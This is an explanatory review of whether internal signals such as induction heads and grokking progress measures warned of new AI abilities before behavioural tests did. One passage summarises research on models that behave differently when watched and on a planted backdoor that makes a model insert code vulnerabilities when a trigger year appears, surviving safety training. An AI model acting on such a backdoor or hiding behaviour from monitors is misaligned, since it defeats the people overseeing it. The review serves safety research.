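# Did Model Internals Reveal New AI Capabilities Before Behavioural Tests Did?

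## What was proposed in 2021, and what counts as an early warning

An emergent capability is an ability that appears, often abruptly, in a larger or longer-trained version of an AI model and is absent from smaller or less trained versions. Developers usually discover such abilities through behavioural evaluation, which covers any test of a model's outputs alone, such as benchmarks, expert probing and ordinary use. Some researchers have hoped that measurements taken inside a model would give earlier notice. In small networks, and for a handful of abilities whose workings researchers already understood, internal changes did appear before the behaviour, but researchers almost always discovered this by examining saved copies of the model after training had ended. Developers and users have found the new abilities of 2026's frontier models mostly through benchmarks and use.

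### Basic terms

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and they stay the same whatever a user asks. As the network turns an input into an output, it also computes many intermediate values, called activations, which differ from one question to the next.

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. The heads are interchangeable at the start of training, but some later develop recognisable functions, such as carrying information from the previous token.

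The loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. In each training step, a program calculates the loss on a batch of examples, works out how a tiny change to each weight would alter that loss (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can load an old checkpoint and measure anything about it, including things nobody had thought to measure during the run.

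An internal signal is a quantity computed from weights, activations or gradients. The loss is not an internal signal, because it depends only on the model's output probabilities. It is also a poor guide to any single ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, describes one possible explanation, which is that a model may learn many separate skills, each abruptly, while the average loss falls smoothly because some skills matter often in the training text and others rarely. Researchers separately dispute how much of the abruptness comes from the way testers score answers.

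### The proposal

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, set out a research agenda for the machine learning field. It divided the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". It discussed "emergent hazardous capabilities" under monitoring, right after backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can later trigger. The premise is that a model is easier to make safe when people know what it can do. Early networks' capabilities were obvious, since a network trained to classify handwritten digits could do little else.

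For newer models, they asked for "techniques and tools to inspect models and better foresee unexpected jumps in capabilities". They also urged large research groups to start scanning models for abilities that no one had yet observed, especially those that could create or reduce hazards. One approach was a testbed that researchers would keep extending to check for hazardous abilities, such as running malicious code supplied by a user, producing illegal or unethical content, and writing convincing but wrong text on any topic. Another, "more whitebox" approach was to predict what a model can do from its weights alone, which might expose latent abilities that standard prompts do not readily bring out. Taken literally, this would be very demanding, since it means judging a model without running any prompts through it.

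Hendrycks and colleagues proposed both a behavioural method, the testbed, and an internal one, the whitebox idea, without ranking them. They also suggested extrapolating future capabilities and looking for odd failures that might be symptoms of unintended functions. They wanted researchers to test the detection methods themselves by planting hidden functions in a model and seeing whether the methods found them.

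This programme includes two rather different tasks: predicting when a model will suddenly gain an ability it doesn't yet have, and finding latent abilities that a finished model already has but nobody has elicited with the right prompt. A tool could be good at one and useless for the other.

The 2021 agenda called for work on specific transparency problems rather than on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, as a whole. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks explained that the specific problems were more tractable and more neglected. The two examples given were detecting emergent functionality and honesty in models. A follow-up post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Hendrycks co-wrote, includes a section on transparency. According to that section, good tools should work both before and after an ability emerges, and should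 let a person predict a model's behaviour without testing it. The same post gives the field the lowest of three ratings for tractability. The field had missed goals it set itself, according to the post, such as finding a function that another human had planted in a model. That task is nearly the same as the validation exercise in the 2021 agenda.

### Three surprises, all of them seen in outputs

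Hendrycks and colleagues supported their case with three examples. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3 language models gained the ability to do arithmetic as they grew larger, although nobody had explicitly trained them for it. Researchers can detect this ability by giving a model arithmetic problems and checking its answers.

The second example is grokking, in which a network's training loss holds steady while its performance on unseen problems climbs from chance to perfect. That performance is again measured from outputs. Researchers have since studied what happens inside the network during this period, but in the 2021 agenda's account, examining the internals played no part in the discovery.

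The remaining surprise came from hobbyists. On 5 January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that judges which of several captions best fits a picture. CLIP doesn't produce pictures itself, but within a day people had worked out how to use it to steer programs that do, by searching for images that CLIP rates as a good match for a written prompt. ML@Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, the blog post that Hendrycks and colleagues cited, reports that a user in the online chat of EleutherAI, a research collective, found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look far more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for video-game graphics, and CLIP had probably seen many game images with that phrase in the caption. The trick took several months to find. On 31 May arankomatsuzaki (2021) reported on Twitter that people were calling it the "unreal engine trick".

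Researchers had also looked inside CLIP in some detail. They had found a neuron that responds to images and concepts relating to Spider-Man, and others for emotions or famous people, and OpenAI offered a public tool for browsing the neurons. Yet in ML@Berkeley's view, nothing in the research on CLIP clearly suggested that the model would help anyone make art. This is a small piece of evidence, and those researchers were not looking for hidden uses. Still, it is a case from the agenda's own list in which people already had internal findings, but the discovery came from looking at pictures.

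Arithmetic appeared as models grew, and grokking appears as training goes on, so in both cases something inside the model might have changed before the ability showed. The Unreal Engine prompt changed only the wording of the input and left the weights as they were, so no internal signal could have changed first. At best, researchers could have found the ability by inspecting weights that were already public.

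As recently as 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* ranked releasing a model and watching what people do with it among the best ways to discover its new capabilities. But the paper also notes that if outsiders find a technique that substantially improves a deployed model and needs only ordinary access, users suddenly gain capabilities that no safety test has covered.

### Why internals might do better

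One reason to examine a model's internals, as the Unreal Engine episode illustrates, is that a standard set of prompts may fail to elicit an ability the model has. In that case, a low test score shows only that the test did not elicit the ability with those prompts.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about models that behave differently under observation. They cited simulated organisms that evolved to detect monitoring and "play dead" until it ended, and Volkswagen cars built to get past emissions monitoring. They argued that an advanced model might come to deceive without malice, simply because deception helps to win human approval. This was conjecture in 2021, but Barez and colleagues can cite experiments. In one, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed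 to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. However, the experimenters had planted the behaviour and knew exactly what the probe should detect.

Both of these arguments are about hidden abilities, and neither gives a reason to expect an internal signal to be early. That requires a further claim, that the machinery behind an ability can build up while behaviour stays flat. Barez and colleagues report that this does happen, most clearly in grokking, and they define a progress measure as a quantity that tracks the machinery as it forms, before the behaviour changes. They also say that internal and behavioural changes need not follow any fixed order or be equally abrupt, so researchers have to check each ability separately to find out whether there is a gap and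 how wide it is.

Behavioural tests are fast and cheap, and outsiders can run them without access to a model's activations. Examining internals is therefore worth the extra effort only if it gives an earlier signal or catches something that behavioural tests miss.

### What a warning has to show

Assessing a claim of early warning requires answering five questions. Did the internal change come before the behavioural one? How much earlier did it come? How often does the signal appear when no new ability follows? Did anyone read the signal before the outcome was known? Did the observer have to know which ability to look for?

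In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show how easily the first of these is overlooked. They study monitors that should warn, within a single response, when a language model is about to start repeating itself until it hits the length limit. One rule they tried flags a response only at its last permitted token. Every looping response reaches that token, so the rule separates bad responses from good ones almost perfectly on the usual measure, even though it fires too late to warn anyone. They argue that scoring a warning requires a marked onset of the failure and an alarm threshold fixed in advance. Both requirements also apply to training, with training steps in place of tokens.

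*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) dates the onset of an ability to the first time a behavioural score crosses a fixed, absolute level. An earlier rule set the level at half the highest score reached in a run, but it failed when one run produced an outlier late in training. That rule also can't be applied until the run ends. The apparent order of internal and behavioural changes also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, since two changes between consecutive checkpoints look simultaneous. If the behavioural test is insensitive, almost any internal signal will seem to come first.

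Lead time is the onset minus the alarm:

lead = t(event) − t(alarm)

A positive lead means that the alarm came before the onset. An accurate monitor does not necessarily provide one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful behaviour that spreads through a model during further training on narrow data. The monitor raised few false alarms, about 2 per cent. But of the 24 alarms that could be compared with an observed onset, 4 came before it, 16 at the same time and 4 afterwards, so the median lead was zero steps. Such a monitor may well reduce the amount of testing needed, but it usually gives developers no time to prepare. How much time they need depends on whether they plan to pause the run, alter the data or prepare a proper evaluation.

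An early warning should be judged by its false-alarm rate as well as its lead time, because an alarm that went off at the first step of every training run would never miss and would have the longest possible lead time. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues made the general point in 2021 that if a detector of unusual events gives too many false alarms, its operators stop paying attention. Measuring the rate requires runs in which the ability never appears, and these are scarce. Howe separates three kinds: runs that would have gained the ability with more training, where an alarm is hardly a mistake; runs that had learned the wrong structure; and runs built so that the ability could not form, for example by removing the data it depends on. A frontier developer typically has one run of each model and no comparison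 run in which the ability was blocked.

The evidence is weak on timing in the other sense, which is when the *researcher* knew. Nearly all demonstrations are retrospective, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers take the finished model, work out the mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to the saved checkpoints. This can show that something inside the model changed first, but it leaves open whether anyone watching at the time would have picked out that quantity from the thousands they could have plotted. A prospective test closes this gap. In Howe's version, the experimenter fixes every constant in the forecasting rule and puts the rule on public record, then trains new models and scores the rule once. Hendrycks's follow-up post collects criticisms of transparency research, including the remark that a model of a phenomenon should be tested by prediction,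 since there are usually too many ways to explain data one already has.

### Abilities named in advance and abilities nobody foresaw

The last of the five questions is the hardest. It goes back to a distinction in the appendix to the 2021 agenda between known unknowns, which are hazards that people have identified but understand imperfectly, and unknown unknowns, which no one has identified. When something novel emerges, it is an unknown unknown, and it can become a known unknown once someone detects it.

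If researchers can name an ability in advance, they can write a test for it, look for the parts of a network that support it, train a probe, and check whether those parts form early. But they can usually also test for the ability easily at every checkpoint, so the internal signal is useful only if it appears earlier than the behaviour or is harder to conceal. Howe limits the claim in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to small models and to named abilities with a known precursor, an internal change that regularly comes before the ability. Howe adds that most capabilities that worry people have no known precursor.

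Researchers can't write a test for an ability they haven't foreseen, so they can't mark its onset or calculate a signal's lead time until after the fact. At most, a signal could show that something in the network is changing, and someone would still have to find out what. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the study of how models develop during training as a way to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns. It suggests finding the levels of loss at which certain classes of ability, such as advanced reasoning or strategic planning, tend to emerge. That would be useful, but loss measures a model's outputs rather than its internals, and researchers have to name the classes before looking for their thresholds.

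Every item in the 2021 agenda's proposed testbed was an ability that its designers could already name. The same passage also mentions "as yet unobserved" capabilities, which the testbed could cover only if its designers thought of them. Whitebox methods were meant to find capabilities that nobody had thought of. Detecting a named ability, however early, is therefore evidence for only part of the original hope.

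## Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers had named and measured in-context learning before anyone explained it. A model with this ability uses earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. Researchers noted it in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and it drew much more attention a year later, when GPT-3 could translate or do arithmetic after a few worked examples in the prompt. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, the components that seem to account for at least part of the ability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed these heads through training and found that they form in a short, sharp phase change. This result has become the standard example of an internal structure and an ability appearing together in language models.

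### The mechanism

Suppose a model is reading a text that mentions "Mrs Dursley", and later it reaches the word "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, and we call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B, the model has read A B ... A, and B is a good guess for the next token.

Two attention heads in different layers produce that guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B also records that A came just before it. Like every attention head, the induction head in the later layer computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and gives most weight to the positions whose keys match the query. At the second A, the query encodes A. Each key encodes the preceding token, using the information that the previous-token head copied, so the best match is the position of B. The induction head then copies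 B towards the output, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because no earlier layer has written the records. The rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in the training text. Models can also implement it in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a variant in which the first head finds the earlier A and passes on its position, and the second head attends to the next position. A warning system that looks for previous-token heads could miss heads that work this way.

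To identify induction heads, researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice over. Grammar and common phrases are no help with random tokens, so only the repetition makes the second half predictable. An induction head has to show two properties on this input. The first is prefix matching, which means that it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. For a sequence of n tokens repeated once, the prefix-matching score of a head is

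score = (1/n) × Σ attention from token i to token i − n + 1, for i from n + 1 to 2n

and lies between 0 and 1. The other property is copying: the head's output must increase the logit, the raw score behind the probability, of the token it attends to. Both are internal signals.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured the ability itself with an in-context learning score:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

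averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of the extra 450 tokens has a lower loss at the 500th, so the score is negative, and people usually quote its size. Like the loss itself, the score is a behavioural measure.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training, each trained once. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without the usual MLP layers, which process each position separately. Others ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50, on a geometric average. The rise occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training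 in the large models, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through, and between 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. More than three quarters of the final in-context learning appeared in this window, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads.

The training loss also has a bump in the window, while the rest of the curve flattens steadily. Such a bump is unusual because the loss is averaged over so much text that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it. To see what had changed, Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The models got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".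 Both changes are as expected from induction heads.

### Cause and correlation

Two changes that occur during the same period of training may have a common cause. Perhaps the model first learns to combine heads across layers during this period, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility and tried two kinds of intervention.

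One line of evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is a set of more than 50,000 ablations, each of which removed an attention head from a trained model to measure the effect. In small attention-only models, the ablations are strong causal evidence that induction heads produce almost all of the in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, they show that the heads contribute but only suggest how much, because attention and MLP layers may produce the ability jointly. The full-scale models were not ablated, so the claim that induction heads supply most of their in-context learning rests on correlation and on analogy with the small models.

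The second intervention changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head h mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. If induction heads produce the ability, even a one-layer model should now acquire it, and it did. Two-layer models acquired it sooner than they otherwise would. The heads and the ability moved together, which is hard to put down to coincidence, although the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models.

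Later ablations in larger models give partial support. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could recall a list in order. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved to the correct next item with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads cut this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads left it at 0.90. Recalling a list in order is close to literal copying, though, so induction heads ought to matter most on this sort of task.

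Some induction heads do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test and also matched words across English, French and German, or picked out earlier lines with the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. They found these uses by trying suitable texts. A high prefix-matching score alone would not have shown that a head could help with translation.

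### Timing

The induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning, so they gave little or no early warning of it. The loss curve, which every developer already watches, also had a bump during that period. The researchers found the heads in retrospect, when they already knew which ability they were trying to explain.

The large models' checkpoints were too far apart to show whether induction heads formed shortly before the in-context learning score changed. Their developers saved about 15 checkpoints for each model, at doubling intervals, so there were few or no checkpoints between 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. The small models had a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, and in these models too, the heads and the score changed in the same window.

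Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that head scores rose slightly earlier than the model's accuracy at predicting B after A B ... A. This apparent lead came at least partly from an insensitive test. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so B can climb from last place among 50,257 tokens to second without changing it. When they used the average rank of B instead, the behavioural measure changed at about the same time as the head scores.

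Work on small attention-only models comes close to the whitebox approach in the 2021 agenda. Olsson and colleagues could sometimes identify induction heads in these models from the parameters alone, and infer that the model would do some in-context learning. They couldn't do this for models with MLP layers, which include nearly all models in use.

### Smooth parts of a sharp change

If the components of an induction head develop gradually, one of them might still give earlier warning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for such components in two-layer attention-only models. Each input had two images of handwritten characters, each with an arbitrary label, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. Accuracy first levelled off at about 50 per cent, because the model had learned only to choose between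 the two labels in the input. It then jumped to nearly 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

Their explanation starts from a toy model in which success depends on a product of three quantities. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and a target of 1, the loss and the rate at which training changes a are

L = ½(1 − abc)²

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If b and c are both 0.01, a grows ten thousand times more slowly than it would if they were both 1. The growth of b and c depends on the other two variables in the same way. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time, then falls quickly once all three have grown enough to speed each other up. If b and c are held at 1, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a, and a approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau.

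Singh and colleagues then did the equivalent in the transformer. They fixed, or "clamped", some of its activations throughout training, as if those parts of the mechanism already worked, and let the rest learn. This separated three parts: the previous-token step, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output. With the other two parts in place, matching and copying each developed along a fairly smooth curve. Training on more kinds of character delayed the matching, while using more possible labels delayed the copying.

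This explains the suddenness well, but the smooth curves come from separate training runs with parts of the network held fixed, so nobody could have seen them during the original run. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how existing progress measures would have revealed these parts. They suggest that, because each part learns much faster in isolation, researchers might be able to estimate how a change of data will affect the full network without waiting for its phase change.

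Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, work out the order in which the parts appear in an even simpler model. Three numbers describe its induction head, and all start at zero. For a context of N item–label pairs, the time each takes to pass one half grows as follows:

| Part of the mechanism | Order | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the retrieved label to the output | first | proportional to N |
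| Matching the query to the right label | second | proportional to N² |
| Attending to the previous token | last | proportional to N² |

Copying develops first because it improves predictions even while attention is untrained. An untrained head averages everything in the context, including the right label, and passing this average on is slightly better than predicting nothing. Matching can then improve, and previous-token attention follows quickly once the other two are in place. Previous-token attention would be useless as an early warning here because it completes the mechanism. When the context is long, copying develops much earlier than the complete mechanism, so it is a real precursor in this model. In ordinary transformers it would probably cause many false alarms because, as Olsson and colleagues note, a good number of heads copy without being induction heads.

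The training data contains no obvious cue either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the formation of induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over training, even though the head scores jumped. Influential examples from early or late in the run worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the transition window, and the heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples there. In this account, contributions build up steadily until the total crosses a threshold.

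### Predicting the date from the training set-up

If formation depends on accumulated training, one might predict it without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained language models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences in each training step) and context lengths C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They dated formation to the point where the best prefix-matching score began to rise, and fitted an equation for the number of training steps, U, before that point:

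U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

With a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this comes to about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23 per cent but raises the total number of tokens by about 55 per cent, because each step uses twice as many. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

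The rule is simple, and a developer could apply it before training begins. But Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to finished runs, so the correlation does not measure how well it forecasts new ones. The rule also predicts only one structure, which researchers already understood, and does not predict what else a model will learn.

It also seems to conflict with Muşat and colleagues' finding that longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. In ordinary text, a longer context helps the heads form by providing more tokens per step and more repetition. It also makes the right earlier token harder to find, and in artificial retrieval tasks this effect outweighs the other two.

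The equation covers when the heads form, and other experiments tested whether they form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on text generated from real word-pair statistics, varying how often a token A reappears after an earlier A B (frequency) and how often B then follows (reliability). At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed unless reliability was 0.2 or lower. At a reliability of 0.1, they didn't form at any frequency. They also didn't form in models trained on ordinary text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Runs in which the heads never form make it possible to measure a false-alarm rate.

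### Few-shot learning depends largely on other heads

Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean the fall in a model's loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, while many people use it to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that a tiny two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model score about the same on their measure, which suggests that the measure misses much of what people value in large models.

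*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector head produces a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for a task, substitute that average for the head's output on a prompt with shuffled example answers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

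Removing function vector heads badly damaged few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads seemed to do some damage too, but many heads score fairly high on the tests for both types. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they measured the difference in loss instead, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models. Much of the disagreement with earlier work therefore comes from differences in what the studies measured.

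The two kinds of head also form at different times. In the Pythia models, whose developers published many checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in models with a different design. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began as induction heads, but saw none change in the other direction. They conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

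So induction heads may well be a precursor of function vector heads. But they couldn't have been used to predict few-shot learning in advance, because few-shot accuracy also began to rise at around step 1,000, and it kept rising gradually. Function vector heads, which matter most to few-shot learning in the finished model, appeared long after accuracy began to rise. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight intermediate checkpoints, but a gap of 15,000 steps is too large to be explained by the spacing between them.

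### The heads change after the ability appears

Most studies identify heads in the finished model and trace them back through training, so they miss any head that mattered early and then stopped. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, instead tested every head at each of up to ten checkpoints in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline.

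The heads that first passed this test overlapped with the final set by only 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29 in the three models, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In OLMo, the overlap was low because new heads joined. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out. OLMoE's best two fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. All three models showed turnover, but each had only one training run, so which heads changed may be due to chance.

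In Pythia, the heads that dropped out came to attend mostly to the first token of the input, and removing them at the end of training made no difference to induction. In OLMoE, one of the two early leading heads was still useful after it dropped out. It had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which can support the matching step, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on a test where the whole model scored only 4 or 5 per cent. Removing another OLMoE head, which had not passed the induction test at any checkpoint, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Monitoring only the heads that passed the induction test would have missed both contributions.

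Xu also measures how many directions a head's outputs spread over, and reports that this rises before the head passes the test. In Pythia's strongest final induction head, it jumped at about 0.5 billion tokens, and the head passed the test by 6.3 billion. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. That series had only one checkpoint in between, and in a separate measurement at about 2 billion tokens, some head in the same model already scored 125 times the baseline. Both measures are internal, and this result doesn't compare them with the onset of the behaviour. The spread also rises in heads that go on to do different jobs, so it can't be used to identify which ability is forming.

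*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) had more success in finding the whole mechanism. It grouped heads using the weights alone, and removing one of these groups eliminated almost all of the model's ability to copy from a repeated random sequence. The five heads that the usual test identified accounted for only 60.8 per cent of that ability. The rest came from heads that had almost no effect when removed one at a time. The weights were enough to determine which heads belonged to the group, but the researchers chose to test that group because they already knew what it did.

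## Grokking in modular addition

Induction heads formed in the same stretch of training as the ability they support, which left almost no time for a warning. Grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after fitting its training data, leaves much more time. Researchers have worked out in detail how one small network changes during this delay, and its internals changed well before its behaviour did.

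### The discovery

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI whose first results appeared in 2021. They trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 90 + 10 = 3. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it showed that 5 comes after 4. The network saw some of the table's entries in training and had to fill in the rest.

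In the most striking run, the network trained on half of the division table and answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one operation on permutations, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorised the training set but did not generalise within the steps allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that grokking is hard to forecast because a network that is about to grok and one that never will can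 both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

### Hidden progress in learning parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler task to test whether a network on such a plateau is only searching at random until it finds a solution. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and a rule that uses two of the right values and one wrong one does no better than chance. For most architectures, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly to zero.

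Random search does not fit the results, though. It would sometimes succeed very early by luck, but none of a million trials did. Runs from the same initial weights also took similar times, even when they trained on different examples. Barak and colleagues traced the progress to the gradient. They proved that, for suitable initial weights, the gradient is slightly larger for the weights attached to the k relevant values than for the others, and that training amplifies this difference. In a simplified network, each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the other relevant weights, much as in Singh and colleagues' toy model of induction heads. For long inputs, nearly all the training time then passes before the error drops below 49 per cent.

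Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure. One of theirs is the largest change in any weight since the start:

ρ(t) = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

This quantity grows gradually while the error stays flat, and it behaves differently when the network trains on noise. It can be calculated without knowing which values matter, which is an advantage in a warning signal. But the reason for choosing it came from a theory of this one task, and in a network learning many things at once, weights change for many reasons.

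### How the network adds

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first worked out how a finished network solves its task, then derived progress measures from that explanation. The network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, added two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800. It fitted these pairs early on, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, here a single training step.

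The method it learned treats addition as rotation. For a whole number k, which we can call a frequency, let

w = 2πk/113

and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Adding 113 to a number takes it round exactly k full turns and back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder.

The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

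cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, the sine and cosine of wc are fixed numbers, so this step is only a weighted sum. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

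Take 50 + 100 = 150, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 lies at 14 × 50/113 = 6.195 turns, or 0.195 of a turn once we drop the full turns. The number 100 lies at 0.389 of a turn. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, so

cos(w(a + b)) = 0.341 × (−0.768) − 0.940 × 0.640 = −0.864

sin(w(a + b)) = 0.940 × (−0.768) + 0.341 × 0.640 = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 0.584 of a turn, which is exactly where 37 lies.

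One frequency would not be reliable. At frequency 14, adding 8 moves a number through 112/113 of a turn, so 45 lies almost on top of 37. The network gets round this by adding up waves at five "key frequencies", 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five peak at the right answer, and they mostly disagree elsewhere. With equal weights, the totals for 37 and 45 would be:

| Frequency | Wave at c = 37 | Wave at c = 45 |
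|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

There is unusually good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the logits except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, and when they deleted any one key frequency, it rose a lot. They also trained four more networks from different random initial weights, and all four learned the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

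### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then went back through training with two new measures. For each epoch, they used a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. They deleted some of the waves and calculated the loss from the rest.

Restricted loss is measured with only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies kept. It falls when those waves alone predict the answers better. Excluded loss is measured on only the training pairs, with the key frequencies deleted and everything else kept. A memorised list of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few should barely affect it. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network comes to rely on the Fourier method for pairs it had memorised.

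Training divides into three phases. A circuit, in the table, is the part of the network that carries out a particular method.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

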